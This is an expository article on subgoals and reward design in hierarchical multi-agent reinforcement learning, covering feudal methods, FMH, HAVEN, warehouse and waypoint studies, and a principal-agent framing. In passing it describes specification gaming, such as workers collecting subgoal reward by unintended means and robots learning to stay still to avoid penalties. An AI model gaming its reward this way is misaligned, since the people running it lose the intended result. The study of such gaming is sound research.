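# Subgoals and reward design in hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning

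## Background: many agents, several levels, one task

Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to carry out one task. A high-level policy splits the task into subgoals for lower-level agents, which usually earn reward for reaching them. Researchers have tried the approach on simulated warehouses, factories and games, and the same structure now appears in software where one language model hands parts of a job to other models. The system's behavior depends heavily on where the subgoals come from and what each agent receives reward for.

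### Learning from reward

Our example is a team of robots that must deliver packages in a warehouse, and we start with just one robot. At each time step, the warehouse has a *state*, which consists of where the robot is, what it is carrying, what is on the shelves, and which orders are waiting. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or lifting a crate. The state then changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number, say +1 for a delivered package and a small penalty for every time step. The robot's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

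Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a delivery that comes fifty steps later counts for only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, times as much, so the robot has a reason to hurry even without a time penalty. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) sets out this framework under its usual name, the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from a particular action in that state. When the value function is used to train a separate policy, researchers call it the *critic* and the policy the *actor*.

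### Many learners at once

With two dozen robots on the floor, the standard replacement for the earlier model is the partially observable Markov game. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) defines it roughly as follows. The game has N agents and a set of states. Each agent i receives a private observation oᵢ instead of the state itself. The observation might cover the agent's own order and whatever is in range of its sensors, and the agent uses it to choose an action aᵢ. The next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), and each agent then receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N). These rewards may be identical, merely different, or in direct conflict.

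If all agents share one reward, the problem is fully cooperative, but it can still be hard to solve. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains that in the worst case, the computation needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem for a single agent that sees everything, but essentially doubly exponentially for a cooperating team with partial views. Part of the reason is that one observation may leave out something that matters, so a good policy generally has to depend on the whole history of observations.

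*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac et al., 2022), a project of the logistics firm Dematic and the University of Edinburgh, simulates warehouses where vehicles carry goods and pickers load them. Every agent observes the others' locations and destinations, but in Dematic's own simulator, which uses layouts based on its customers' warehouses, a vehicle sees only its own order. Rewards in that simulator are individual. A picker gets 0.1 for each item it puts on a vehicle, a vehicle gets 0.1 for each item it receives and another 0.1 for delivering the order, and every agent loses 0.01 per time step.

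Having many learners creates three problems. The first is that each learner's environment changes. Suppose a robot learns that the left-hand aisle is quick. The aisle is quick only as long as the other robots keep out of it, and they are learning too, so the same action in the same state starts to produce different results for reasons unrelated to the robot's own behaviour. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that this also undermines experience replay, the common technique of storing old transitions and learning from them again, because the stored transitions reflect teammates' policies that have since changed.

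The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. The "Large" layout that Krnjaic and colleagues tested has 24 workers and 1,276 item locations. A single controller choosing a destination for every worker would have at least 1,276²⁴ combinations to consider, or more than 10⁷⁴. Giving each worker its own policy avoids this joint choice but brings back the shifting environment.

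Finally, a shared result does not show which agents earned it. If deliveries go up on Tuesday, any of the 24 workers may be responsible, and some may have hindered the others. Lowe and colleagues describe a case in which N agents each choose between two actions at random, and the team earns a reward only when all the choices match. The probability that one sampled trial pushes the policies in the right direction is proportional to 0.5^N, so each added agent halves it. Working out each agent's contribution is the problem of *credit assignment*, which has a large literature.

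### Training together, acting apart

The most common response to these difficulties is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, which normally happens in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone. Amato places this between two simpler arrangements, a central controller that runs the whole team even after training and agents that learn entirely separately. The compromise suits the warehouse because every robot's position is available in a simulator but may not be available to a robot on the floor.

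MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues introduced, is one of two algorithms that come up constantly in this literature. It trains a separate critic for each agent on the observations and actions of all the agents, while each agent's policy uses only its own observation. Because each critic takes everyone's actions as input, changes in the other agents' policies no longer make the environment appear to change. Separate critics also let the agents have different or even opposed rewards.

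*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) presents MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), which extends PPO to teams. PPO is a popular single-agent method that limits how much one update can change a policy. In MAPPO, the agents share a reward, and a value function with access to global information guides their training but is not used afterwards.

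MADDPG itself is no longer widely used, according to Amato, though its central critic is very common. The benefit of the central information is less certain than its popularity suggests. Yu and colleagues also tested a version of their method, MAPPO, in which the value function gets only local observations. This version did about as well as MAPPO on most of a set of StarCraft combat tasks. In the card game Hanabi, where players must infer what others know, MAPPO did clearly better with five players, with an average score of 23.04 against 20.75 for the local version.

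### Two kinds of hierarchy

A central critic does not shorten a long task. If a delivery takes three hundred small movements, the robot still has to learn three hundred decisions from a reward at the end. Hierarchy is meant to help with this, but the term has two separate meanings.

*Hierarchy in time* means that a decision holds for several steps. Its standard formal unit is the *option*, which Sutton and colleagues define with three parts: an initiation set I (the states in which the option may start), a policy π (how to act while it runs) and a termination condition β (the probability of stopping in each state). For a robot, "fetch the crate from shelf 12" could be an option. It may start whenever the robot is carrying nothing, its policy drives to the shelf and lifts the crate, and it ends with probability 1 once the crate is on board. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step.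 In the basic version, β depends only on the current state, so an option cannot have a time limit, such as a hundred steps. Letting the policy and β depend on everything since the option began makes a time limit possible.

A robot that chooses among options is in a *semi-Markov decision process*, where a decision takes a variable number of steps τ. The reward for choosing an option is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_τ, where r₁, …, r_τ are the rewards for each step while the option runs. The value of the state where the option ends is discounted by γ^τ. Otherwise, the usual learning methods apply. The robot makes a handful of choices instead of hundreds of movement decisions, so information about a late delivery travels back through far fewer decisions.

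Options also have drawbacks, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) discusses. A fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour. For example, if "fetch the crate" always takes the main aisle, an agent that chooses only among options can't take the side-door route, even if that route is better. And when nobody supplies good options in advance, finding them can take more data and computation than solving the original task without a hierarchy.

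*Hierarchy among agents* means that one agent directs others. The directing agent is the *manager* and those it directs are *workers*.

A system can have hierarchy in time without hierarchy among agents, or the reverse. A lone robot with a repertoire of options has hierarchy only in time. A dispatcher that sends every robot a new instruction at every time step has hierarchy among agents, but none of its decisions lasts longer than a step. Ahilan and Dayan built a system with hierarchy among agents and had to add hierarchy in time by hand. Their system extends feudal learning, an older single-agent scheme in which a manager sets subgoals for a worker, to teams of agents acting at once. The manager could send a new message at every step, and before training it changed subgoals too fast for a worker to reach any of them. Ahilan and Dayan therefore made it repeat each message, for eight steps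 of a 25-step episode in one of their experiments.

The early work on hierarchical learning for teams used no manager. Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh (2001), in *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave every agent the same tree of subtasks and let the agents coordinate as equals. Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar (2003) give a fuller account in *Extending Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time, Average-Reward, and Multi-Agent Models*. In their main test, four automated vehicles carry parts and finished assemblies between a warehouse and four machines. Each vehicle's tree has jobs such as "deliver material to machine 1" at the top, with navigating, loading and unloading below them. A vehicle knows only which top-level job each of the others is doing, not where they are. It scores a job by adding the value of doing the job itself to the value of completing the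 rest of the task, given the jobs the others have taken.

Vehicles that cooperated through that limited channel moved more goods than "selfish" vehicles, which learned without it, and beat three scheduling rules common in industry. The selfish vehicles improved slightly faster at first but then became erratic, because several would choose the same job and all but one would have to wait. The tree also raised throughput. In a version with room for one part at each station, a single learner with the tree had reached a throughput of 2.6 after 70,000 simulated seconds, compared with 0.07 for a single learner without any hierarchy. The scoring treats the value of doing a job as independent of what the other vehicles are doing, a simplification that would fail in a building where they block one another's way.

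Krnjaic and colleagues combine both hierarchies. Their manager assigns each worker a zone of the warehouse, the worker picks a location inside it, and a conventional route-planner finds the path there. In the Large layout, with 22 zones, a worker now chooses among roughly 58 locations instead of 1,276. The manager still has 22²⁴ possible assignments, about 10³², so the combinatorial explosion is smaller but remains. They measure success by pick rate, in order-lines (one item and its quantity) per hour. In the Large layout the best hierarchical method reached 1,371, against 1,263 for the same learning algorithm without a manager and 1,230 for the better of two industry rules. In the smallest layout a method without a manager did slightly better, 1,053 to 1,031. These results come from simulations, but they are what one would expect if the manager helps mainly by cutting down large sets of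 choices.

### From intended aim to behaviour

Between what a warehouse operator wants and what a robot does there is a chain with five links.

| Link | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Intended aim | What the designers want, whether or not any reward captures it | Packages leave on time, nobody gets hurt, robots last |
| Task reward | The number the environment or an evaluator gives for performance on the whole task | +1 per delivery, minus a little for each time step |
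| Subgoal | An intermediate target that one policy sets and another tries to reach over several steps | "Robot 4: get to shelf 12" |
| Subgoal reward | What a worker receives for progress towards its subgoal | Minus the robot's distance from shelf 12 |
| Behaviour | What the agents actually learn to do | Robot 4 reaches shelf 12, perhaps by cutting off two others |

The subgoal and its reward are separate links because the same subgoal can go with very different rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Pateria, Subagdja and colleagues (2023), also lists the two as distinct components of a subtask. A robot told to "get to shelf 12" could receive a single reward on arrival, or a small one at every step for being closer, and robots trained on the two versions may well learn to drive differently. Some systems have no reward tied to the subgoal. In the warehouse of Krnjaic and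 colleagues, a zone restricts where a worker may go but does not affect its reward. In Ahilan and Dayan's system, by contrast, only the manager receives the task reward, and the worker's reward depends on its distance from the target the manager named, even when that target is the wrong one.

A mismatch can arise at any level. In the warehouse study, there is one at the top, between the intended aim and the task reward. The study trains for pick rate and lists travel distance and energy use as later additions, because these affect maintenance costs, running costs and the welfare of human staff. Until they are added, a policy that gains one more order-line per hour counts as an improvement even if it wears out the pickers. Further down, a manager may choose subgoals that do not add up to a delivery, or a worker may find an unintended way to collect its subgoal reward, which researchers call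 specification gaming. Training by itself corrects only the mismatches that lower some agent's reward. The algorithm does not receive the intended aim as an input, so a gap between the aim and the task reward does not show up in the training figures, and someone has to look for it in the agents' behaviour.

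## How a manager's subgoal becomes a worker's reward

When a warehouse manager sends robot 4 to shelf 12, the instruction affects what the robot learns only if a rule converts it into a reward. Designers have written quite different rules, and they disagree most about how much of the task reward the robot should also receive.

### What counts as a subgoal

Klissarov and colleagues formally define a goal in three parts, and the definition applies equally to a subgoal. The goal vector g goes into the worker's policy as an extra input. The goal reward function r^g assigns a number to every state. The continuation function γ_g, with values between 0 and 1, acts as a discount factor that can change from step to step and sets the timescale for reaching the goal. For "get to shelf 12", g could be the shelf's coordinates, r^g could be minus the robot's distance from them, and γ_g could drop to 0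 on arrival. The robot can then learn one policy, π(a | s, g), for every shelf in the building.

The same papers also use several related terms, often loosely. An option's definition contains no target, although designers often train its policy on a subgoal reward. Two different options, such as going by the main aisle or the side door, may lead to the same shelf. "Skill" is the informal word for any behaviour that lasts several steps, though some recent work uses it for the label that selects the behaviour. A role, such as picker or vehicle, is an ongoing share of the team's work and is never complete. A waypoint, such as shelf 12, is only a place on a route and exists whether or not anyone has sent a robot there.

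A message is any signal from one agent to another, and it becomes a subgoal when a rule ties it to a target and a reward. The zones in the warehouse of Krnjaic and colleagues meet only half of this definition, because they give workers a target but carry no subgoal reward. The manager has no separate measure of success either, since its reward is the sum of what the workers earn between receiving a zone and reaching the location they picked inside it.

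### The feudal rule

The idea that a manager should completely control its workers' rewards comes from Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They tested it in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a goal in an unknown place. They split the maze into quarters, split each quarter into quarters, and so on, and assigned a manager to every region at every level. A manager can order a move north, south, east or west, or a search inside the current region. Only the lowest level moves the agent. Every manager uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state. The state includes the order from above.

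The system relies on two principles. Under *reward hiding*, a worker is rewarded for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake, and gets nothing for missing it even if it accidentally completes the manager's own task. This lets the lower levels become competent before the system has found the goal. Under *information hiding*, a worker has no access to the task its manager was given, and a manager observes the maze only at the resolution of its own choices.

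Reward hiding needs a matching rule for how managers learn. Suppose the manager orders robot 4 to shelf 12, the robot goes to shelf 7 instead, and a delivery follows. The delivery is not evidence that shelf 12 was a good order, because the robot didn't follow it. Dayan and Hinton therefore update a manager's estimates only when every level below has followed its orders.

The feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because many of its early moves did not follow any manager's order, so the managers learned nothing from them. Later it learned the way to the goal much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was again slow to stop searching the old location, but it then explored efficiently because it had already learned how to get from any region to its neighbours. They made little effort to tune either system and advised interpreting the learning curves with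 caution.

They also described the method's drawbacks. A worker must learn every subtask its manager might set, whether or not it is useful. The division into quarters led the trained agent to go north from one square where south was better. A manager with a coarse view may also lack details that determine what happens next, which in bad cases makes its problem insoluble. AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a more encouraging later result, a proof that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at all levels of a feudal hierarchy. But each level can learn its job correctly even if the work is poorly divided, and the wrong turn north came from the division.

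### A direction instead of a place

A maze has obvious quarters. A video game that arrives as pixels does not, and Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had to find something else for a manager to ask for. Their Manager and Worker are two parts of one neural network that plays alone. The Manager converts each screen into a list of numbers, the latent state s_t, using an encoding that it learns during training. Its subgoal g_t is a direction in the space of those numbers. The Worker's subgoal reward is

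$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

where c was 10 in the experiments. For each of the last ten steps, the formula takes the direction that the Manager gave then and compares it with the way the state has moved since. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a move at right angles and −1 for the opposite direction, and the reward is the average. In two dimensions, if the Manager pointed along (1, 0) and the state has since moved by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A move of (0.3, 0.4) scores the same 0.6, so this reward pays for heading the right way and ignores how far the Worker gets.

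Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions because a Worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be reused in many places, such as "swim up for air" in the submarine game Seaquest.

The Manager learns from the task reward alone, through the update

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t\,\nabla_\theta \cos\left(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\right)$$

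Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and A^M_t is the *advantage*, the return that followed minus the return the Manager's value function predicted. The update turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the state moved over the next c steps if the return was higher than predicted, and away from that direction if it was lower. The update treats the states as fixed numbers. Otherwise the Manager could presumably raise the cosine by changing its encoding until every movement lined up with its subgoals, one of the "trivial solutions" that Vezhnevets and colleagues wanted to avoid.

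Training the whole network at once on the task reward would have been simpler. "FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" argues that the manager's goal g would then be just another internal variable, with no meaning as a target for the worker. A version trained that way did significantly worse.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" relaxes the feudal rule that the Worker is rewarded only for meeting its subgoals. Its Worker maximises R + αR^I, the task return plus a weighted subgoal return. A purely feudal version, in which the Worker received only the subgoal reward, beat the other ablated versions in the comparison but lost to the full system. The best α depended on the game. Higher values went with higher scores on Gravitar and Amidar, but the best value could be lower on other games.

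The gains were largest in games with long stretches between rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. There, a comparable network without a hierarchy stayed at 400 points until about 900 million training steps. The feudal network passed 400 points in under 200 million steps and eventually reached 2,600, and its subgoals clustered at sensible places such as the ladder and the key. On Seaquest and Breakout, where long-range planning seems to matter less, the network without a hierarchy did best.

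### Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies, step by step

In both systems, each manager directs one worker at a time. Ahilan and Dayan called this the "too many chiefs" problem, and their Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH) method gives one manager several workers that act at once.

Ahilan and Dayan's main test has a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of the landmark the listener should reach, but cannot move or see the listener. The listener can move and sees where every landmark is, but does not know which one is the target. In the original version of this task, both agents receive the same reward, which is the negative of the listener's distance from the target. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager and the listener the worker, and changed the training in three ways.

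In one design, the manager has one message for each landmark, and the message it sends determines the worker's reward. If it sends message 7, the worker's reward is proportional to the negative of its distance from landmark 7. The other messages use the same formula with a different landmark. The worker observes the message, so it can compute the reward itself. The manager still receives the task reward.

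The workers trained first, for 10 epochs of 1,000 episodes each. The manager sent messages during this period but did not learn. Because it had not yet learned to favour any landmark, it picked them all about equally often, and the workers practised reaching each one. A manager that learned alongside an untrained worker would tend to undervalue the harder subgoals and might stop choosing them permanently.

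Finally, the manager had to keep each subgoal for eight steps. Once it started learning, it soon chose the correct landmark every time.

The table compares FMH with MADDPG and with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. FMH ran on DDPG, without MADDPG's central critics. Each value is the mean reward per episode in the last of 100 training epochs, divided by the number of listeners. Values nearer zero are better. The last column is for listeners that ignore all messages and go to the centre of the landmarks.

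| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Going to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With three landmarks, MADDPG performed as well as FMH and levelled off sooner, after 24 epochs rather than 56. With twelve landmarks, it performed about half as well as FMH. With ten listeners, MADDPG scored −19.80, slightly worse than if the listeners had simply gone to the centre, so they were getting nothing useful from the speaker. FMH scored −8.96 in the same setting and had not yet levelled off.

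Much of FMH's advantage depends on keeping each subgoal fixed for more than one step. When the manager could send a new message at every step, FMH did about as well as MADDPG, but repeating each message even once improved it greatly. Repetition did not help MADDPG, whose listeners earn no reward for following messages. Training the workers first mattered less, since FMH still outperformed both competing methods without it.

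The designers also chose the set of subgoals by hand, always including the right answer, wrote the mapping from message to reward, and decided which agent would be the manager. A MADDPG speaker and listener have to invent a code for twelve colours with only a shared reward. In FMH the listener's half of that code is in place before training starts, so the speaker only has to learn which message goes with which colour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a hierarchy helps when somebody has already worked out the subgoals. Ahilan and Dayan state the same condition in their abstract, "given an adequate set of subgoals from which to choose", and learning such a set is a separate and harder problem.

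A small game in their appendix shows how the subgoal reward affects coordination. Players X and Y each choose A or B, and both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. There are two equally good outcomes, and without communication the players have no way to settle on one. If X becomes the manager and announces "A", Y gets 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B, whatever X does. Y therefore chooses A, and X, whose own reward has not changed, chooses B and also gets 1. The subgoal removes Y's uncertainty about X, but it also means Y's reward no longer depends on whether their choices differ. If X chose A by mistake, X would get 0 and Y would still get 1.

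### Workers that see part of the task reward

In a second experiment, Ahilan and Dayan hid only part of the reward from the workers. Three listeners had to cover three green landmarks out of six, and only the speaker could see the colours. The listeners were large and could collide, and the agents involved lost 1 point for each collision. Under FMH, the workers received this penalty, while the manager's reward depended only on covering the green landmarks. By the end of an episode, the FMH team had covered more than twice as many green landmarks as the MADDPG team, and its agents collided less than a quarter as often.

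Some of FMH's improvement in collisions may come from how collisions were penalized rather than from having a manager. In MADDPG and DDPG, the whole team shared the penalty for every collision, whereas in FMH only the colliding agents received it. An agent learns faster to avoid a penalty that results from its own movements.

The evidence that a manager can make good use of different workers is clearer. Ahilan and Dayan made one of three workers lighter, and so faster, than the others. When they tested the trained team with two targets nearby and one far away, the manager sent the fast worker to the far target every time.

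Other designs reward the worker both for following the manager's choice and for the team's result. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026), a manager indicates which kind of vehicle should take each order, and a worker then picks the specific vehicle. If the manager gives drones a probability above 0.5 and the worker picks a drone, the worker receives a bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty. It also receives the reward that all the agents share, so its reward also depends on whether the delivery goes well.

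Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *HAVEN*, link the levels without any measure of obedience. Every agent in HAVEN has a high-level policy that picks one of eight numbered commands every three steps and a low-level policy that acts on it, so this is mainly a hierarchy in time. The low-level reward at each step is

$$r_t = r^e_t + \frac{A^h}{k}$$

where r^e is the team's task reward, k is the number of steps that a command lasts, and A^h is the high-level advantage, shared out evenly over those steps. Suppose the high-level value function predicted 10 more points from some position. Three steps later the team has scored 3 of them, and the prediction for the rest of the game is 9. Leaving discounting aside, the advantage is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2, and each of the three steps earns an extra 2/3.

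Xu and colleagues tested each half of this reward alone in two hard StarCraft scenarios. With only the advantage, performance collapsed in one scenario, because the advantage is the same for all three steps and an agent cannot tell which of its actions earned it. With only the task reward, the agents did poorly in the other scenario because they lacked longer-term guidance. Longer commands also hurt performance, which fits the method's theory that improving the low-level policy improves the whole system only if k is not large and the discount factors are close to 1.

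They object that FMH cannot be applied where all agents optimise one shared reward. This is true by definition, since FMH works by giving agents different rewards, but the objection is weaker in practice. The speaker and listener began with a shared reward, and Ahilan and Dayan replaced the listener's.

By contrast, *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) never gives workers the task reward directly. Their only reward is the advantage of the manager above them. In one test, ten agents forage on a grid. An agent that eats an item gains reward for itself, while an agent that delivers the item to a fixed place makes the episode last longer, which can leave everyone better off. On the hardest version, the full method averaged a return of 1,168, compared with 381 when the task reward was added to the workers' own reward and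 375 when workers received only the task reward. On the easiest version, adding the task reward gave 1,682, compared with 1,467 for the full method, though scores varied enough between runs that this difference may mean little. In a second test, where robots explore an area together, the three reward schemes performed about equally.

The task reward helped HAVEN's low-level policies but badly hurt the workers in hard foraging, probably because the two rewards differ in kind. HAVEN's reward is shared by the team, so giving it to every agent encourages them all to improve the team's result. The foragers' reward is individual and immediate, so a worker that receives it has a strong reason to eat now, and the manager's longer view reaches that worker only through the advantage. Whether to hide the task reward from workers seems to depend on whether it rewards them for the wrong thing in the short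 run. Marzi and colleagues also prove that each level's reward is aligned with the overall task, but the proof assumes that one level trains at a time while the others stay fixed, and in practice they train all levels together.

With rewards based on advantage, the designer doesn't have to write a mapping by hand, but the commands have no predefined meaning. In HAVEN, for example, command number 5 doesn't stand for anything in advance, and there is no test for whether an agent has carried it out. Commands can acquire some meaning during training. When Xu and colleagues plotted the agents' choices, one command was mostly associated with attacking and another with moving, at least in some situations. But by the definition at the start of this section, these commands are closer to messages than to subgoals.

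In military training simulations, designers can copy an existing hierarchy instead of inventing one. *Leveraging Organizational Hierarchy to Simplify Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Ustun and Kumar, 2024) describes a scenario in which one side must delay an advancing enemy until reinforcements arrive, on a map of 116 waypoints that human experts picked. The commander earns reward for the delay and assigns each subordinate a waypoint. Subordinates try to reach their waypoints as quickly as possible while dealing with the enemy on the way. Over 20 training runs with different random seeds, the hierarchy earned an average of 89.27% of the maximum possible reward for delay, compared with 76.37% for the same kind of learning algorithm without a hierarchy.

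Liu and colleagues credit the commander with narrowing where the subordinates explore. That is plausible, but the experiment introduced assigned waypoints and separate rewards together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. They also varied how strictly subordinates should follow orders, which bears on how much to hide, but they give no figures for those tests. The enemy followed fixed rules throughout, and a learning enemy might have learned to exploit predictable subordinates.

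### The principal-agent comparison

Ahilan and Dayan describe their manager as solving a *principal-agent problem*. In economics, this problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows things the principal does not and may want something different. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue for applying the theory to any system in which a supervising agent assigns subtasks, though they mainly have language models in mind. They borrow three of its terms. *Moral hazard* is the problem of hidden actions, such as an employee slacking off unobserved. *Adverse selection* is the problem of hidden information, such as a seller knowing that a used car is defective. *Agency loss* is the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the actual outcome.

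In their example, a gold mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work by the miner raises the chance of the larger amount from one third to two thirds. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage, the miner does not work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger amount makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

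The speaker in FMH cannot see the listener, so information is as unequal as in the mine, and the mapping from message to reward acts as the contract. But the miner dislikes hard work before anyone offers a contract, while a simulated worker has no such preference before it is given a reward. If its only reward is minus its distance from shelf 12, it gains nothing by slacking. Rauba and colleagues accept that unequal information does no harm when incentives are fully aligned. The bonus also comes out of the mine owner's profit, which would be $1,500 if the miner worked hard for nothing, whereas a manager gives up nothing by rewarding a worker. The economist's usual trade-off between pay and effort therefore disappears.

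The remaining risk is a bad contract. The manager may choose the wrong shelf as the subgoal, or the designer's formula may reward something other than what the manager needs. Either mistake produces agency loss even when the worker does exactly what its reward specifies.

Conflicts of interest appear when designers build them into the rewards. In FMH, the collision penalty applies to the workers but not the manager. The manager therefore loses nothing directly by sending two workers through the same gap, while a worker may stop short of its target to avoid a collision. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) deliberately includes such conflicts in its model. The manager's reward follows the preferences of the person who wants the work done, while a worker's may depend only on finishing its own tasks on time, so the worker can put those tasks ahead of the whole project. If every agent has the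 same reward function, the model reduces to an ordinary cooperative problem.

Rauba and colleagues argue that all this was largely irrelevant to earlier multi-agent systems because those systems assumed aligned objectives. Feudal methods are an exception, since they have deliberately given workers different rewards from their managers since 1993. The difference was manageable because the designers had written every reward themselves and could see what each worker stood to gain. Workers that are language models are more like human employees, because their earlier training gave them tendencies that no manager's reward created.

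## Where subgoals come from

Ahilan and Dayan's speaker chose from a list of landmarks that the designers had written, and the right landmark was always on it. Most tasks don't come with such a list. A person can work out the subgoals in advance, or an algorithm can produce them during training, and most methods combine the two.

### A menu of named subtasks

*Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind HAVEN) relies on a human designer to break the task into a few simple subtasks and write a rule that checks when each is done. Every agent has its own manager, which picks the next subtask, and its own worker, which carries it out. The possible picks form a *task tree*. The root is the starting situation, each branch is one choice of subtask, and a path from root to leaf is one order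 in which an agent might do the subtasks. The managers learn the order, but the set of subtasks stays fixed, although the abstract describes the method as generating subgoals autonomously.

A worker that completes its subtask receives

$$r = 1 - \beta\,\frac{t}{T}$$

and otherwise it gets nothing. Here t is the time step and T is the maximum length of an episode. With β = 0.5, a subtask completed halfway through the episode earns 0.75. Because the menu is fixed, the workers can train before the managers, as in FMH. A final stage adjusts the managers together, using the whole team's reward.

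A manager issues a new subgoal when the worker finishes the old one or runs out of time. Xu and colleagues added another trigger, a change in the surroundings. A small network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. If two consecutive lists differ sharply, the manager recalculates its probabilities for each subtask, and if those have also shifted enough, it picks a subtask again. They tried this on a single agent that had to find a box, which might be behind a locked door. In one test the box was in the agent's own room. Without the extra trigger, the agent went for the key, passed within sight of the box, unlocked the door, found nothing and came back. With it, the agent went straight to the box. The two versions earned nearly the same average reward, though, so the trigger seems to matter mainly in unlucky cases like this one.

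In the team test, three robots clear five small and five large pieces of trash from a 10-by-10 grid. The menu has four subgoals: find trash, pick up a small piece, pick up a large piece, and put trash down at the recycling station. Robots lose reward for collisions and for every time step. Robots trained with MAPPO, which has no hierarchy, learned to stay almost still because this led to few collisions. The hierarchical robots spread out, and in one run shown in the paper, they had cleared all but two large pieces after 77 steps.

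Their workers were slow, however, taking about 30 steps per subgoal on a grid ten squares wide. This was partly because the other robots kept changing the situation and partly because one policy had to learn several different behaviours. The illustrated run also shows signs of robots interfering with each other's subgoals. Each manager chooses a subgoal without access to the others' choices, so two robots can easily head for the same piece.

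### Waypoints with a safety controller

A menu of subgoals works when a task has a few natural steps. For movement across an open floor, the useful subgoals are positions, and there are too many to list. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent's manager outputs a waypoint every few time steps, as a position relative to the agent. The managers learn with MAPPO from the task reward. The low-level controller is a fixed formula with nothing to train, so the system has no subgoal reward.

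The formula first works out the push that would take the robot straight to its waypoint, ignoring everything in between. It then removes any part of the push that could lead to a collision. For two robots i and j at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, the safety rule is

$$h_{ij} = \left(r_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\right)^2 - \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2 \le 0$$

where r is the required distance and δ is a margin for braking, which grows with the speed at which the robots approach each other. If the two together come to 2 metres and the robots are 3 metres apart, then h = 4 − 9 = −5 and the rule holds.

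The controller turns this inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable μ and requiring h + μ = 0. In the example, μ = 5. The combinations of robot state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. Every point on it is safe, so the controller lets the robot move only along the surface. As the slack approaches zero, the robot can no longer move in ways that would use up the rest of it, but it can still move in ways that keep or increase the distance.

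Guo and colleagues ran each task three ways to separate the effect of the waypoints from that of the controller. The table gives the success rates, which are the percentages of agents that reached their goals and stayed safe throughout.

| Task | Straight to the goal, no safety control | Safety control added | Learned waypoints added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.17 | 49.17 | 87.29 |
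| LidarLine | 33.13 | 48.20 | 85.75 |
| LidarTarget | 59.90 | 70.97 | 71.93 |
| LidarBicycle | 59.17 | 54.67 | 64.67 |
| LinearDrone | 40.00 | 42.87 | 93.67 |
| CrazyFlie | 74.20 | 94.93 | 99.22 |

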